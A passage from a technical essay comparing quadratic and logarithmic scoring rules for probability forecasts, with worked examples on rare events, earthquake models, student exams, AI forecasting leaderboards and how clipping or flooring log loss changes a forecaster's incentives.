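The sum of the farmer's and the owner's losses is a proper score, but a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% could report anything from just above 1% to 50% without changing her score. Adding a small multiple of the quadratic loss makes 20% her single best report, because an honest report minimizes both the expected sum and the expected quadratic loss, and no other report minimizes the quadratic loss.

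### The beta family

Buja and colleagues offer a more flexible way to choose the weights. Their family of rules has two adjustable numbers, α and β, and takes its name from the beta distribution in statistics, which has the same shape:

w(t) = t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1)

| α and β | Rule |
|---|---|
| both −½ | the boosting loss, with even more weight near 0 and 1 than the logarithmic rule |
| both 0 | logarithmic |
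| both ½ | a rule between the logarithmic and the quadratic |
| both 1 | quadratic, at half the usual scale |
| both 2 | a rule with more weight near 50% than the quadratic |
| both growing without limit | after rescaling, the count of wrong calls |

Unequal values of α and β give asymmetric rules. Buja and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 3 for a user who acts when the probability reaches 25%. The weight is then (1 − t)², and the losses are (1 − q)⁴/4 if the event happens and q²/2 − 2q³/3 + q⁴/4 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens receives a penalty of 0.25, three times the penalty for a forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't. Whenever α and β are both positive, the ratio of these two maximum penalties is β/α, as it should be for a user whose misses are β/α times as harmful as her false alarms.

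Keeping α/(α + β) equal to a threshold c while raising both numbers concentrates the rule's weight around c. With α = 1 and β = 99, the weight has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. That would suit the campsite owner but not the farmer, because the weight at 50% is about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight near zero. The rule is still strictly proper, but it gives a forecaster almost no incentive to distinguish 40% from 60%.

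It is easy to set the parameters backwards. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) score AI agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps. At each step the agent states the probability that it will eventually succeed, and the researchers add up the losses over the steps, usually giving more weight to the early ones. Their main measure is logarithmic loss, but they also report quadratic loss and Beta(2,4), the member with α = 2 and β = 4. They argue that a rule with α below β can emphasize overconfidence in success, which may delay an agent's decision to reconsider or hand the task to a person.

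Their formulas reverse this emphasis for the most confident errors. Under Beta(2,4), the penalty is 1/60 for a report of 100% on a run that fails and 1/30 for a report of 0% on a run that succeeds. The weight peaks at a threshold of 25%, and a user who lets an agent continue at a 25% chance of success must think failure does little harm. The rule does penalize failure more than success when the report is 50% (0.011 against 0.004). But 0.011 is already two-thirds of the maximum penalty for a failed run, and going from 90% to 100% adds only about a thousandth of the maximum. On one of their benchmarks, the agent's stated confidence clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%, where the penalties under Beta(2,4) hardly differ for a given outcome. Beta(4,2) would fit the stated aim better, since going from 90% to 100% on a failed run would add 11% of the maximum.

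The choice of rule affected at least one of their results. Some agents run out of steps before anyone can tell whether they succeeded, and a simple shortcut is to score those runs as failures. Raghu and colleagues tested this shortcut on completed runs from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. They hid three-quarters of the outcomes and applied the shortcut to the steps before the cut-off. It lowered the average logarithmic loss by 0.056 and the average quadratic loss by 0.007, making the agent look better, but raised the average Beta(2,4) loss by 0.002. The last figure is small partly because no Beta(2,4) loss can exceed 1/30.

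### Penalties for choosing the wrong class

With three or more possible outcomes, or classes, many users act on the most probable one. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) starts from the objection that both rules can fail these users by scoring a forecast that favours the wrong class better than one that favours the right class.

| Forecast for the three classes | True class | Doubled quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss |
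|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 49%, 0% | second | 0.520 | 0.713 |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | first | 0.653 | 1.079 |

The first forecast favours the wrong class but gives the true one a probability of 49%, while the second favours the right class with only 34%. Ranking the first higher is reasonable when grading probabilities. It looks perverse only to a user who acts on the top class, because she would have been wrong with the first forecast and right with the second.

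The proposed remedy is to add a fixed penalty whenever the top class is wrong. It has to cover the gap between the worst forecast that favours the right class and the best one that favours the wrong class. With c classes, the worst right-class forecast is nearly uniform, with a doubled quadratic loss close to (c − 1)/c. The best wrong-class forecast is close to an even split between the true class and one other, with a loss of about ½. The penalty must therefore exceed

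(c − 1)/c − ½ = (c − 2)/(2c)

for the quadratic rule. The same reasoning gives ln c − ln 2, or ln(c/2), for the logarithmic rule. With three classes these come to 0.167 and 0.405. Ahmadian and colleagues had proposed a quadratic penalty of (c − 1)/c in 2025, which for three classes is four times the minimum. With two classes both minimums are zero, so a yes-or-no forecast on the right side of 50% already beats any forecast on the wrong side.

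A strictly proper rule remains strictly proper when a penalty for a wrong top class is added. A forecaster expects to incur that penalty least often if she gives the highest probability to the class she thinks most likely, and an honest report does this.

However, the argument depends on how the scorer treats ties. If every class tied for first place counts as correct, a forecaster can avoid the penalty altogether by giving all the classes the same probability. If she believes 50%, 30% and 20%, an honest report has an expected quadratic loss of 0.62 plus half the penalty, and a uniform report has a loss of 0.667. Any penalty above 0.093 therefore makes the uniform report better, and the penalty proposed in 2025 was 0.667. Counting every tie as wrong also fails, because a forecaster who believes that two classes are tied for most likely would gain by slightly raising the probability of one.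 Ahmadian shows that a fixed order for breaking ties avoids both problems.

The practical benefit is unproven. Ahmadian used the penalized quadratic score to decide which version of an image classifier to keep during training. Raising the penalty from just above the minimum to the 2025 value improved macro-F1, a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.0036. The 95% interval, −0.002 to 0.009, includes zero.

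For a yes-or-no event, a penalty of this kind only adds weight to the 50% threshold. That may suit the farmer, but the campsite owner would object. If a flood follows a 2% forecast, that forecast has saved her caravans, even though "no flood" was the top class.

### When nobody knows the users

A public weather service can't list everyone who reads its forecasts, let alone their costs. If the right rule depends on the users, the third position may not give such a service a rule to use. It is also open to abuse, because anyone who picks the weights after seeing the results can pick ones that favour her preferred forecaster.

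Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, distinguishes how close a medical prediction is to the patient's true risk from how useful it is in the clinic. The Brier score measures the first, and doctors can examine the second separately. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need to choose weights. Using the Brier score is already a decision to weight all decision thresholds evenly. It gives a ten-point error the same penalty at any level of risk, but a doctor who orders a scan at 5% would not regard 11% as nearly right for a patient whose risk is 1%.

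Defenders of the third position have better replies, the easiest of which is to report scores under several rules chosen in advance. If the rules all produce the same ranking, readers don't need to choose among them. If the rankings differ, readers know that the ranking depends on how the forecasts will be used. But two or three rules are a small sample of the possible weightings, so other rules could still produce a different ranking.

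A plot of average loss against decision threshold, with one curve for each forecaster, compares them at every threshold. The height of a curve at threshold t is the average loss of a user who acts when the forecast probability reaches t. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, she does at least as well under every proper rule, because her average score under any such rule is a weighted average of the heights of her curve. If the curves cross, which forecaster does better depends on the rule.

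Take the earlier case of an event with a true probability of 90%, where the quadratic rule preferred a report of 94% and the logarithmic rule preferred 85%. The extra expected loss above that of a perfect forecast is:

| User's threshold | With the report of 94% | With the report of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 86% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 89% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 91% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 93% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

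Users whose threshold for acting is between 85% and 90% are better off with the report of 94%, and those whose threshold is between 90% and 94% are better off with the report of 85%. Everyone else would make the same decision with either report. The logarithmic rule reverses the quadratic ranking because it gives the second group more weight.

A scorer can calculate these losses without seeing the probabilities if she can find out whether each one is above a chosen threshold. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use this to test language models whose probabilities are hidden. Some services let a user bias the model towards one of two answers by a set amount. Whether the model then gives that answer shows whether the answer's original probability was above the corresponding threshold. The researchers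 draw one random threshold for each question and multiply the loss at that threshold by the threshold's weight. On average, this gives the correct quadratic or logarithmic score.

Drawing thresholds at random adds variance to the score. If they are drawn evenly, the added variance for a single forecast is at most 1/3 under the quadratic rule but has no limit under the logarithmic rule. For a forecast of 0.1% when the event happens, the logarithmic rule's added variance is about 950, because much of the loss comes from very low thresholds that a random draw rarely picks.

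Some scorers need a single number rather than a plot, because they have to pay forecasters or pick a winner, so they must adopt a default weighting. An even weighting gives the quadratic rule if it is spread over probabilities and the logarithmic rule if it is spread over log-odds, so it isn't a neutral choice. Painsky and Wornell's bound also supports the logarithmic rule when the users are unknown, though its guarantee can be very loose for any particular user.

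Scorers rarely know nothing about the users, however. Buja and colleagues point out that people who can't state their costs exactly can often give a range, and they recommend a rule whose weight peaks over that range instead of at a single threshold. For Levinstein's house, a scorer could use the logarithmic weights between 0.01% and 99.99% and no weight outside that range. Up to a constant, this is the same as clipping each forecast to the range and then taking its logarithmic loss. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster who believes one in a million loses nothing by reporting one in ten million. To defend clipping as a default, a scorer has to argue that nobody's decision depends on differences between forecasts beyond those limits.

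## How well each rule separates better forecasters from worse

Under any strictly proper rule, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has the lowest loss on average. But records are limited, and usually every forecaster's probabilities are somewhat wrong. The choice of rule therefore affects how many forecasts it takes for a better forecaster to score better than a worse one. It can also determine which of two mistaken forecasters counts as better.

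### Rare events

Suppose an event happens on 1 occasion in 1,000. One forecaster always says 0%, a second always gives the true rate of 0.1%, and a third overstates the risk at 0.3%.

| Forecast | Expected quadratic loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 0.3% | 0.001003 | 0.0088 |

When the true rate is 0.1%, the quadratic rule puts the forecaster who knows it ahead of the one who says 0% by only one-millionth of a point per forecast. The forecaster who says 0.3% comes last, although she warned that the event could happen. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show that whenever the true probability p is below one half, a forecast of zero has a lower expected quadratic loss than any forecast above 2p. They chose 0.1% as their example because it was close to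 the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there.

The expected quadratic lead over the 0% forecaster reaches twice its standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than luck, after about 16,000 forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, the 0% forecaster's loss becomes infinite the first time the event happens, which has a 95% chance of occurring within 3,000 forecasts. Until then she leads under both rules, because a forecast of 0% has zero loss when the event does not happen. She has a 37% chance of still being ahead after 1,000 forecasts.

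### How many forecasts it takes

A forecast of exactly zero is extreme. In a milder case, the true probability is 1%, one forecaster says 1%, and the other says 0.1%. Each outcome changes the 1% forecaster's lead as follows.

| | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Change in lead if the event happens | +0.0179 | +2.303 |
| Change in lead if it does not | −0.000099 | −0.00905 |
| Average change per forecast | 0.000081 | 0.01407 |
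| Standard deviation per forecast | 0.00179 | 0.230 |

The average change is the regret of the 0.1% forecaster. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995, multiplied by the distance between the two possible changes. If the outcomes are independent, the expected lead after n forecasts is n times the average change, and its standard error is √n times the standard deviation. The lead therefore reaches two standard errors when

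n = (2 × standard deviation / average change)²

This means a scorer needs about 1,960 forecasts under the quadratic rule and about 1,070, a little over half as many, under the logarithmic rule.

The advantage switches sides if the other forecaster is right. When the true probability is 0.1%, the same formula gives about 200 forecasts under the quadratic rule and 470 under the logarithmic one. (These two figures are rough, because 200 forecasts of so rare an event would usually include no event at all.)

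When each forecaster gives the same probability every time, their ranking depends only on how often the event happened. Under the quadratic rule, the 1% forecaster leads if the observed frequency is above 0.55%, halfway between her forecast and the other forecaster's 0.1%. Under the logarithmic rule, she leads if it is above 0.39%, the frequency at which the record is equally likely under both forecasts. The lower threshold makes it easier for her to lead, whether or not she is the better forecaster.

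After 500 forecasts, for example, she leads under the quadratic rule if the event has happened at least three times, and under the logarithmic rule if it has happened at least twice. The chance that the wrong forecaster is ahead is then:

| True probability | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| Average of the two | 6.9% | 6.5% |

If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, no method of picking a winner from the record has a lower average error than the logarithmic rule, because it favors the forecaster who gave the observed outcomes the highest probability. But its advantage here is less than half a percentage point. The rules differ more in the kind of mistake they lead to, since the quadratic rule is more likely to reward a forecaster who understates a rare risk and the logarithmic rule one who overstates it. A flood authority would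 probably accept the extra false alarms that come with the logarithmic rule, but a hospital choosing between two models that trigger an unpleasant biopsy might not.

### Earthquake forecasts

Serafini and colleagues studied this problem for the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international initiative that tests forecasting models against later earthquakes. Researchers there had ranked some models with a score based on gambling, in which each model bets against the others. Serafini and colleagues mainly found that this score is improper, except when two models compete directly. They used the quadratic and logarithmic rules as proper alternatives.

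Earthquake models typically divide a region into cells and give each cell a probability of at least one earthquake over a fixed period. In the simplest test, Serafini and colleagues took 10,000 cells with the same true probability and compared a forecast of 0.1% with a forecast one third as large. They calculated a confidence interval for the expected difference in scores and chose a model only if the whole interval lay on one side of zero.

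| True probability | Rule | Chooses the right model | Chooses the wrong model | Makes no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Quadratic | 20.8% | 0.05% | 79.1% |
| 0.1% | Logarithmic | 30.3% | 0.05% | 69.6% |
| 0.033% | Quadratic | 15.5% | about 0 | 84.5% |
| 0.033% | Logarithmic | 15.5% | about 0 | 84.5% |

With 10,000 cells and only 3 to 10 earthquakes expected, the test usually reaches no decision under either rule. The logarithmic rule does better when the larger forecast is right, entirely because of records with exactly 12 earthquakes. Such a record is compatible with a true rate as low as 6.2 earthquakes per 10,000 cells, which is just above the logarithmic dividing line between the two models (6.1) but below the quadratic one (6.7). A decision for the larger forecast therefore takes at least 13 earthquakes under the quadratic rule.

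When the smaller forecast is right, the rules tie at 10,000 cells only because earthquakes come in whole numbers. The study found that with 20,000 cells the logarithmic rule is less likely than the quadratic rule to produce a decision in that case, and more likely when the larger forecast is right. Repeating the calculation for 20,000 cells gives these chances of choosing the right model:

| True probability | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
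|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36% | 53% |
| 0.033% | 50% | 35% |

Because risk varies between real cells, the researchers ran a more realistic test using a published five-year forecast for Italy, with 8,993 cells. They treated its probabilities as the truth, simulated earthquakes from them, and compared the true forecast with versions that multiplied every probability by the same factor. Under the quadratic rule, a version with a thousandth of the true probabilities has a better expected score than one with four times the true probabilities. The logarithmic rule reverses that order. In a cell with a true risk of 1 in 1,000, the first version gives 1 in a million and the second gives 1 in 250, which seems more useful for any civil protection purpose.

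The two rules also weight the simulated earthquakes differently. Each version of the forecast multiplies the true probabilities by a fixed factor, so every earthquake changes the logarithmic lead by the same amount wherever it strikes, apart from a tiny correction for the probability each forecast gave to no earthquake there. The quadratic lead changes roughly in proportion to the cell's probability, so an earthquake in one of the quietest cells hardly affects it.

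Researchers simulated 10,000 records to check how often a standard 95% confidence interval contained the true expected difference in score. For the logarithmic rule, it did so between 88% and 96% of the time. For the quadratic rule, the intervals were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide, because the score differences had a lopsided distribution with two peaks. They concluded that the standard method was usable for the logarithmic rule but not for the quadratic one. When events are rare, a two-standard-error lead in quadratic loss may therefore be weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems.

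These calculations all assume that outcomes are independent. Earthquakes, loan defaults and election upsets cluster, so 2,000 forecasts of them may provide much less evidence than 2,000 forecasts of independent events would. Serafini and colleagues suggest a test that allows for such correlations, which would be needed under either rule.

Some researchers say that the logarithmic rule may suit a public alarm system, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and that the quadratic rule may suit uses where overconfidence is less dangerous. This agrees with the argument that a rule should be chosen for the decisions it serves.

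### When a few outcomes dominate

Serafini and colleagues also report a complaint that a few observations can unduly sway scores based on likelihood, because these scores have no limit. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 99.99% that fails adds 9.21 nats to the loss, about as much as 13 forecasts of 50%. Under the quadratic rule, it adds about as much as four. One such failure can hide a real difference in skill on the other questions in a mixed set.

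The complaint is weaker when all the forecasts concern equally rare events. In the contest between 1% and 0.1%, the 1% forecaster's expected lead after 1,000 forecasts is 0.081 under the quadratic rule and 14.1 nats under the logarithmic rule. One extra event would raise the quadratic lead by 22% and the logarithmic lead by 16%, so the quadratic result depends slightly more on each event. Any proper score has to rely on the few events that occur, because they contain most of the information.

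Relying on a few outcomes is a more serious problem when some of them are recorded incorrectly. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong outcome for 1% of events. A perfectly informed forecaster gives a probability of 99.99% to events that are certain to happen, but the records show them happening only 99% of the time. Measured against those records, her regret is 0.036 nats under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the quadratic rule.

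The two numbers are on different scales, so they are easier to compare as errors in forecasting a fair coin. Under the logarithmic rule, the clerk's mistakes carry the same penalty as forecasting a 63% chance of heads on every toss, compared with 51% under the quadratic rule.

They can also change her rank. A less well-informed rival who says 95% for the same events beats her under the logarithmic rule, with a regret of 0.025 nats, but loses under the quadratic rule, where his regret is 0.0016, about 16 times hers. If the scorer cares about the events themselves, the quadratic ranking is right.

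The quadratic rule doesn't protect against every recording error, however. If 0.1% is correct in the earlier example of forecasters who say 1% and 0.1%, and the clerk again gets 1% of outcomes wrong, the recorded frequency is about 1.1%, mostly from events that never took place. This is above the dividing line under both rules, so with enough forecasts the forecaster who says 1% will win under both.

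A scorer could recheck the recorded outcome whenever a confident forecast fails. This would catch the errors that cause the largest penalties, but it would miss any that favour a confident forecaster. Random checks avoid that bias but take more work to find the same number of errors. Limiting how extreme a forecast can be also limits how much any single error can change a score.

### Right 97 times out of 100

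The two rules can rank forecasters differently even when their records are equally accurate. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and both favour the correct side on the same 97. One always assigns 99.9% to the side she favours, and the other always assigns 90%. The quadratic rule gives the first forecaster the better score, while the logarithmic rule gives it to the second.

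| | Says 99.9% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each correct answer, quadratic | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Loss on each wrong answer, quadratic | 0.998 | 0.81 |
| Average quadratic loss | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Loss on each correct answer, logarithmic | 0.001 | 0.105 |
| Loss on each wrong answer, logarithmic | 6.908 | 2.303 |
| Average logarithmic loss | 0.208 | 0.171 |

The 99.9% forecaster does better under the quadratic rule. Compared with the 90% forecaster, her three mistakes add 0.56 to her total penalty and her correct answers subtract 0.97. Under the logarithmic rule, the mistakes add 13.8 nats and the correct answers subtract only 10.1, so the 90% forecaster does better.

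The 99.9% forecaster scores better under both rules if there are two or fewer mistakes, and the 90% forecaster does if there are six or more. The rules disagree if there are three, four or five mistakes.

With 100 questions, neither lead is strong evidence that one forecaster is better. If the questions are independent and each favoured answer really has a 97% chance of being right, the quadratic lead is only about 1.2 standard errors and the logarithmic lead about 0.5. Reaching two standard errors would take about 280 questions for the quadratic lead and about 1,900 for the logarithmic lead. The rules would still disagree with more questions, because the scorer would only become more certain that the quadratic rule favours the 99.9% forecaster and the logarithmic rule favours the 90% forecaster.

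The two rules still disagree because the 99.9% forecaster is closer to the true probability of 97%, while the 90% forecaster is closer to the true odds of about 32 to 1. The 99.9% forecast is 2.9 percentage points too high, and the 90% forecast is 7 points too low. In odds, 99.9% is 999 to 1, about 31 times too high, and 90% is 9 to 1, about 3.6 times too low.

As with the reports of 94% and 85%, which forecaster is more useful depends on the user's threshold. An editor who publishes claims that are at least 95% likely to be true would wrongly hold back a 97% claim on the advice of the 90% forecaster. An engineer who must be 99% certain before skipping an inspection would wrongly skip it on the advice of the 99.9% forecaster.

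### Rankings of students

The rules also disagree on real records, though not always for the same reason. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, examined five years of midterm exams from a graduate course in decision analysis at Stanford University. The 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. Their instructors had graded them with the logarithmic rule, and Bickel rescored the same answers with the quadratic and spherical rules.

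He used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, to compare the students' rankings under the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The correlation ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 for individual questions and was 0.991 for total exam scores.

Individual students' ranks can change a lot even when correlations are high. Averaged over the questions, the tenth of students hurt most by a switch to the quadratic rule would have lost about 5.1% in rank, or around 10 places in a class of 200. On one question, a tenth of students would have lost at least 21%, or around 42 places. Gains would have been smaller, at about 1% for a tenth of students.

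An earlier experiment by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, which Bickel reanalyzed, had a similar pattern. Thirty people made weather forecasts with three to eight possible outcomes. The correlation between their quadratic and logarithmic rankings was 0.876, but one person would have moved up 11 places under the quadratic rule and another down 9.

On a single question, these shifts arise because the quadratic rule isn't local. With four options, a student's mark depends on how she divided probability among the wrong answers as well as on the probability she gave the right one. The shifts have nothing to do with curvature, so they aren't evidence about confident errors.

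The quadratic and logarithmic rules rank all forecasters identically on a single question with two options, even though they penalize confident errors differently, because any probability not given to the correct option must go to the only other one. In Bickel's simulations with 200 students, the average rank correlation between the two rules was 1.000 for two options, 0.983 for four and 0.956 for eight.

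Curvature can affect rankings when a scorer adds up scores from several questions, as it did for the forecasters who were right 97 times out of 100. The 0.991 correlation for total exam scores may therefore reflect both causes, and Bickel's figures don't separate them. Testing curvature alone would require the same forecasters to answer many yes-or-no questions.

The exams also show that the quadratic rule would have produced the unfair marks Bickel objects to on every question in every year. On a typical question, a student could have assigned the correct answer a probability up to 6 percentage points lower than a classmate did and still received the same or a higher quadratic mark. On one question, the gap reached 14 points.

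The comparison also uses answers that the students gave knowing their instructors would score them with the logarithmic rule. Some might have answered differently under another rule.

### AI forecasting leaderboards

Several organizations now rank AI systems by how well they forecast real events, and they have chosen different rules.

| Leaderboard | Main score | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
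| ForecastBench | Quadratic, adjusted for difficulty | Superforecasters, surveyed in 2024 | July 2026: the best AI systems are statistically level with them |
| Prophet Arena | Quadratic, alongside calibration and betting returns | Prediction-market prices | October 2025: GPT-5 at 0.184, market at 0.187 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | Logarithmic | Ten professional forecasters | Summer 2026: the professionals lead by 0.26 points, which is not significant |

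The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In autumn 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead of every AI model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The ForecastBench leaderboard now uses an index from 0% to 100%. According to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

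The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system, the highest-ranked, was 0.41, which is almost no evidence that its accuracy differed from theirs. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

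The adjustment for difficulty is necessary because average scores depend heavily on the questions. Someone who correctly says 50% for a series of coin tosses has an expected average quadratic loss of 0.25. Someone who says 90% for events that are really 99% likely has an expected average of 0.018, even though every forecast is too low. Serafini and colleagues suggest that average Brier scores can be used to compare earthquake models even if they cover entirely different cells, but that comparison would reward a model for covering easy cells.

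The comparison on ForecastBench depends heavily on the adjustment, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered later questions. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that testing several AI systems every two weeks makes it likely that one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but both objections are reasonable.

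Prophet Arena takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi and uses the market's prices as its baseline instead of a panel of people. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored 23 models on 1,367 events settled by October 11, 2025. GPT-5 had the lowest quadratic loss of the five models the paper highlights, but its lead over the market was 0.003, smaller than the margin of error of about 0.006 on each score. The models compared are now more than a year old.

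The ranking changed with the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 came third of the five on quadratic loss, second on betting returns and first on calibration. Yang and colleagues also compared the best- and worst-calibrated models and found that the best, OpenAI's o3, was much more reliable when it gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Such forecasts were common. The quadratic rule rewards accuracy on them but scores 99% and 99.9% almost the same, so logarithmic scoring might have separated the models differently.

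Metaculus ranks the models in FutureEval by head-to-head scores, which it describes as "essentially differences in log scores". Professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions, so comparing them requires no adjustment for question difficulty.

In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored 20 points per question less than a team of ten professionals. In spring 2026 the bots were 1.25 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap has since shrunk to 0.26 points (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

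Metaculus multiplies differences in logarithmic score by 100, so the summer 2026 gap of 0.26 points is 0.0026 nats per question. One bad forecast could easily outweigh it. Metaculus accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%. If one side says 99.9%, the other says 50%, and the event doesn't happen, their scores differ by about 620 points. Averaged over 100 questions, roughly the number that the professionals answer each season, that is 6.2 points per question, or 24 times the gap. A team's combined forecast will rarely be so extreme, but the example shows why a gap this small is no evidence that either side is better.

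Quadratic and logarithmic scoring give similar overall results. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. ForecastBench's quadratic scores support this conclusion, and FutureEval's logarithmic scores come close to supporting it.

But that agreement doesn't test the rules, because the leaderboards also differ in their questions, their human forecasters and how they combine forecasts. None of these results includes scores for the same human and AI forecasts under both rules. That comparison would need only the existing probabilities and outcomes. It would be most informative on questions where someone gave a probability below 10% or above 90%, since between those limits the logarithmic regret is always between 2 and about 11 times the quadratic regret. Outside them, a few overconfident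 forecasts could put an AI system level with the professionals under one rule and well behind them under the other.

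## What each rule leads a confident forecaster to report

A proper rule rewards honesty only if the scorer applies it exactly and the forecaster cares about nothing except her expected loss. In practice, scorers often alter the logarithmic rule to avoid infinite penalties. Forecasters may also dislike risk, want to beat their rivals, or have to pay for their evidence.

### Three ways to avoid an infinite penalty

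Anyone who uses the logarithmic rule has to decide what to do about a wrong forecast of 0% or 100%. With a limit of 0.001, the options are:

- **Clipping.** The scorer counts a report of 0% as 0.1% and a report of 100% as 99.9%.
- **Flooring.** The scorer leaves the report alone but never charges more than −ln 0.001, or 6.908 nats.
- **Report limits.** The forecaster can't enter a figure below 0.1% or above 99.9%, as on Metaculus.

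All three cap the penalty at 6.908 nats, but they don't give the forecaster the same incentives.

| | Clipping | Flooring | Report limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a report of 0% if the event does not happen | 0.001 | 0 | not accepted |
| Loss on a report of 0% if it happens | 6.908 | 6.908 | not accepted |
| Best report for a belief of 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Best report for a belief of 0.05% | anything from 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

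Clipping keeps the rule proper but not strictly proper, as in the example of Levinstein's house. Someone who believes 0.05% wants to be counted at 0.1%, and any report from 0% to 0.1% is counted that way. Report limits lead to the same losses, but readers see 0.1% instead of an unsupported 0%. Under either method, a forecaster who is certain and right loses only 0.001 nats per forecast.

The choice of clipping limit can still decide which agent scores better. Raghu and colleagues, for example, clipped at one in a million. Suppose an agent forecasts a 100% chance of success on every run and fails one run in ten. Its average logarithmic loss is 1.38 nats with their limit and 0.692 with a limit of one in a thousand. An agent that always forecasts 50% has a loss of 0.693 with either limit, so the overconfident agent does far worse with the first limit and slightly better with the second.

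The limit matters even more on a coarse scale. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained a language model to state its confidence in an answer as a whole number from 0 to 10. They used logarithmic scoring, clipped at 0.001 and 0.999, and argued that clipping has a minor effect if the limit is small enough. But a model that can say only 9 or 10 has to choose between 90% and certainty, and the limit determines when certainty becomes the better choice:

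| Rule | Say 10 instead of 9 if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Quadratic | 95.0% |
| Logarithmic, clipped at 0.001 | 97.8% |
| Logarithmic, clipped at 0.000001 | 99.1% |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe a limit at both ends of the scale, but the formula they print limits only reports near 0. As written, the formula makes the penalty infinite for a wrong answer reported with a 10, so a model with any doubt should never report 10.

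### A floor that rewards false certainty

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that flooring makes the logarithmic rule improper, even though it affects only the largest penalties. They used the quadratic rule for their main training runs and tried a logarithmic rule with a floor of 0.001 in a separate comparison.

Their proof takes a forecaster who gives the unlikely outcome a probability δ that is below the floor. Her expected losses are:

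Honest report: −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + δ × 6.908

Report of 0%: 0 + δ × 6.908

If the unlikely outcome occurs, the forecaster's penalty is 6.908 nats whichever report she gives. If the likely outcome occurs, a report of 0% has no penalty, while an honest report of δ has a penalty of −ln(1 − δ). The false report of 0% is therefore always better. Clipping avoids this by giving reports of 0% and 0.1% the same penalty of 0.001 nats when the likely outcome occurs.

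The incentive extends to some beliefs above the floor. Write ε for the floor. If δ is above ε, an honest report has an expected loss of −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) − δ ln δ, and a report of 0% has an expected loss of −δ ln ε. The false report wins when

δ ln(δ/ε) < −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ)

For small δ the right-hand side is close to δ, so the condition becomes ln(δ/ε) < 1, or δ < eε. With a floor of ε = 0.001, the approximate cutoff is 0.00272 and the exact cutoff is 0.00271. The losses on either side of the cutoff confirm it.

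| Belief about the unlikely outcome | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss if she says 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.00395 | 0.00345 |
| 0.20% | 0.01443 | 0.01382 |
| 0.27% | 0.01867 | 0.01865 |
| 0.28% | 0.01925 | 0.01934 |
| 0.50% | 0.03148 | 0.03454 |

The best report is always either the forecaster's true probability or 0%. Above the floor, the ordinary logarithmic rule applies, so the honest report is best. Among reports below it, 0% is best, because lowering the report doesn't change the score if the unlikely outcome occurs and improves it slightly if it doesn't.

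With two outcomes, the forecaster gains at most about 0.001 nats by lying, and her report moves by less than 0.3 percentage points. With many outcomes, the distortion can be much larger. Suppose a tournament has a favorite with an 80% chance of winning and 100 outsiders with a 0.2% chance each. An honest forecast has an expected floored loss of 1.421 nats, while giving the favorite 100% lowers it to 1.382, so the floor gives her an incentive to report 100% instead of 80%.

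### When the records contain mistakes

Recording errors also change the best report. If the clerk again gets 1% of outcomes wrong, a forecaster who wants a good score should predict what the clerk will record, so she should report about 99% for an event that is certain.

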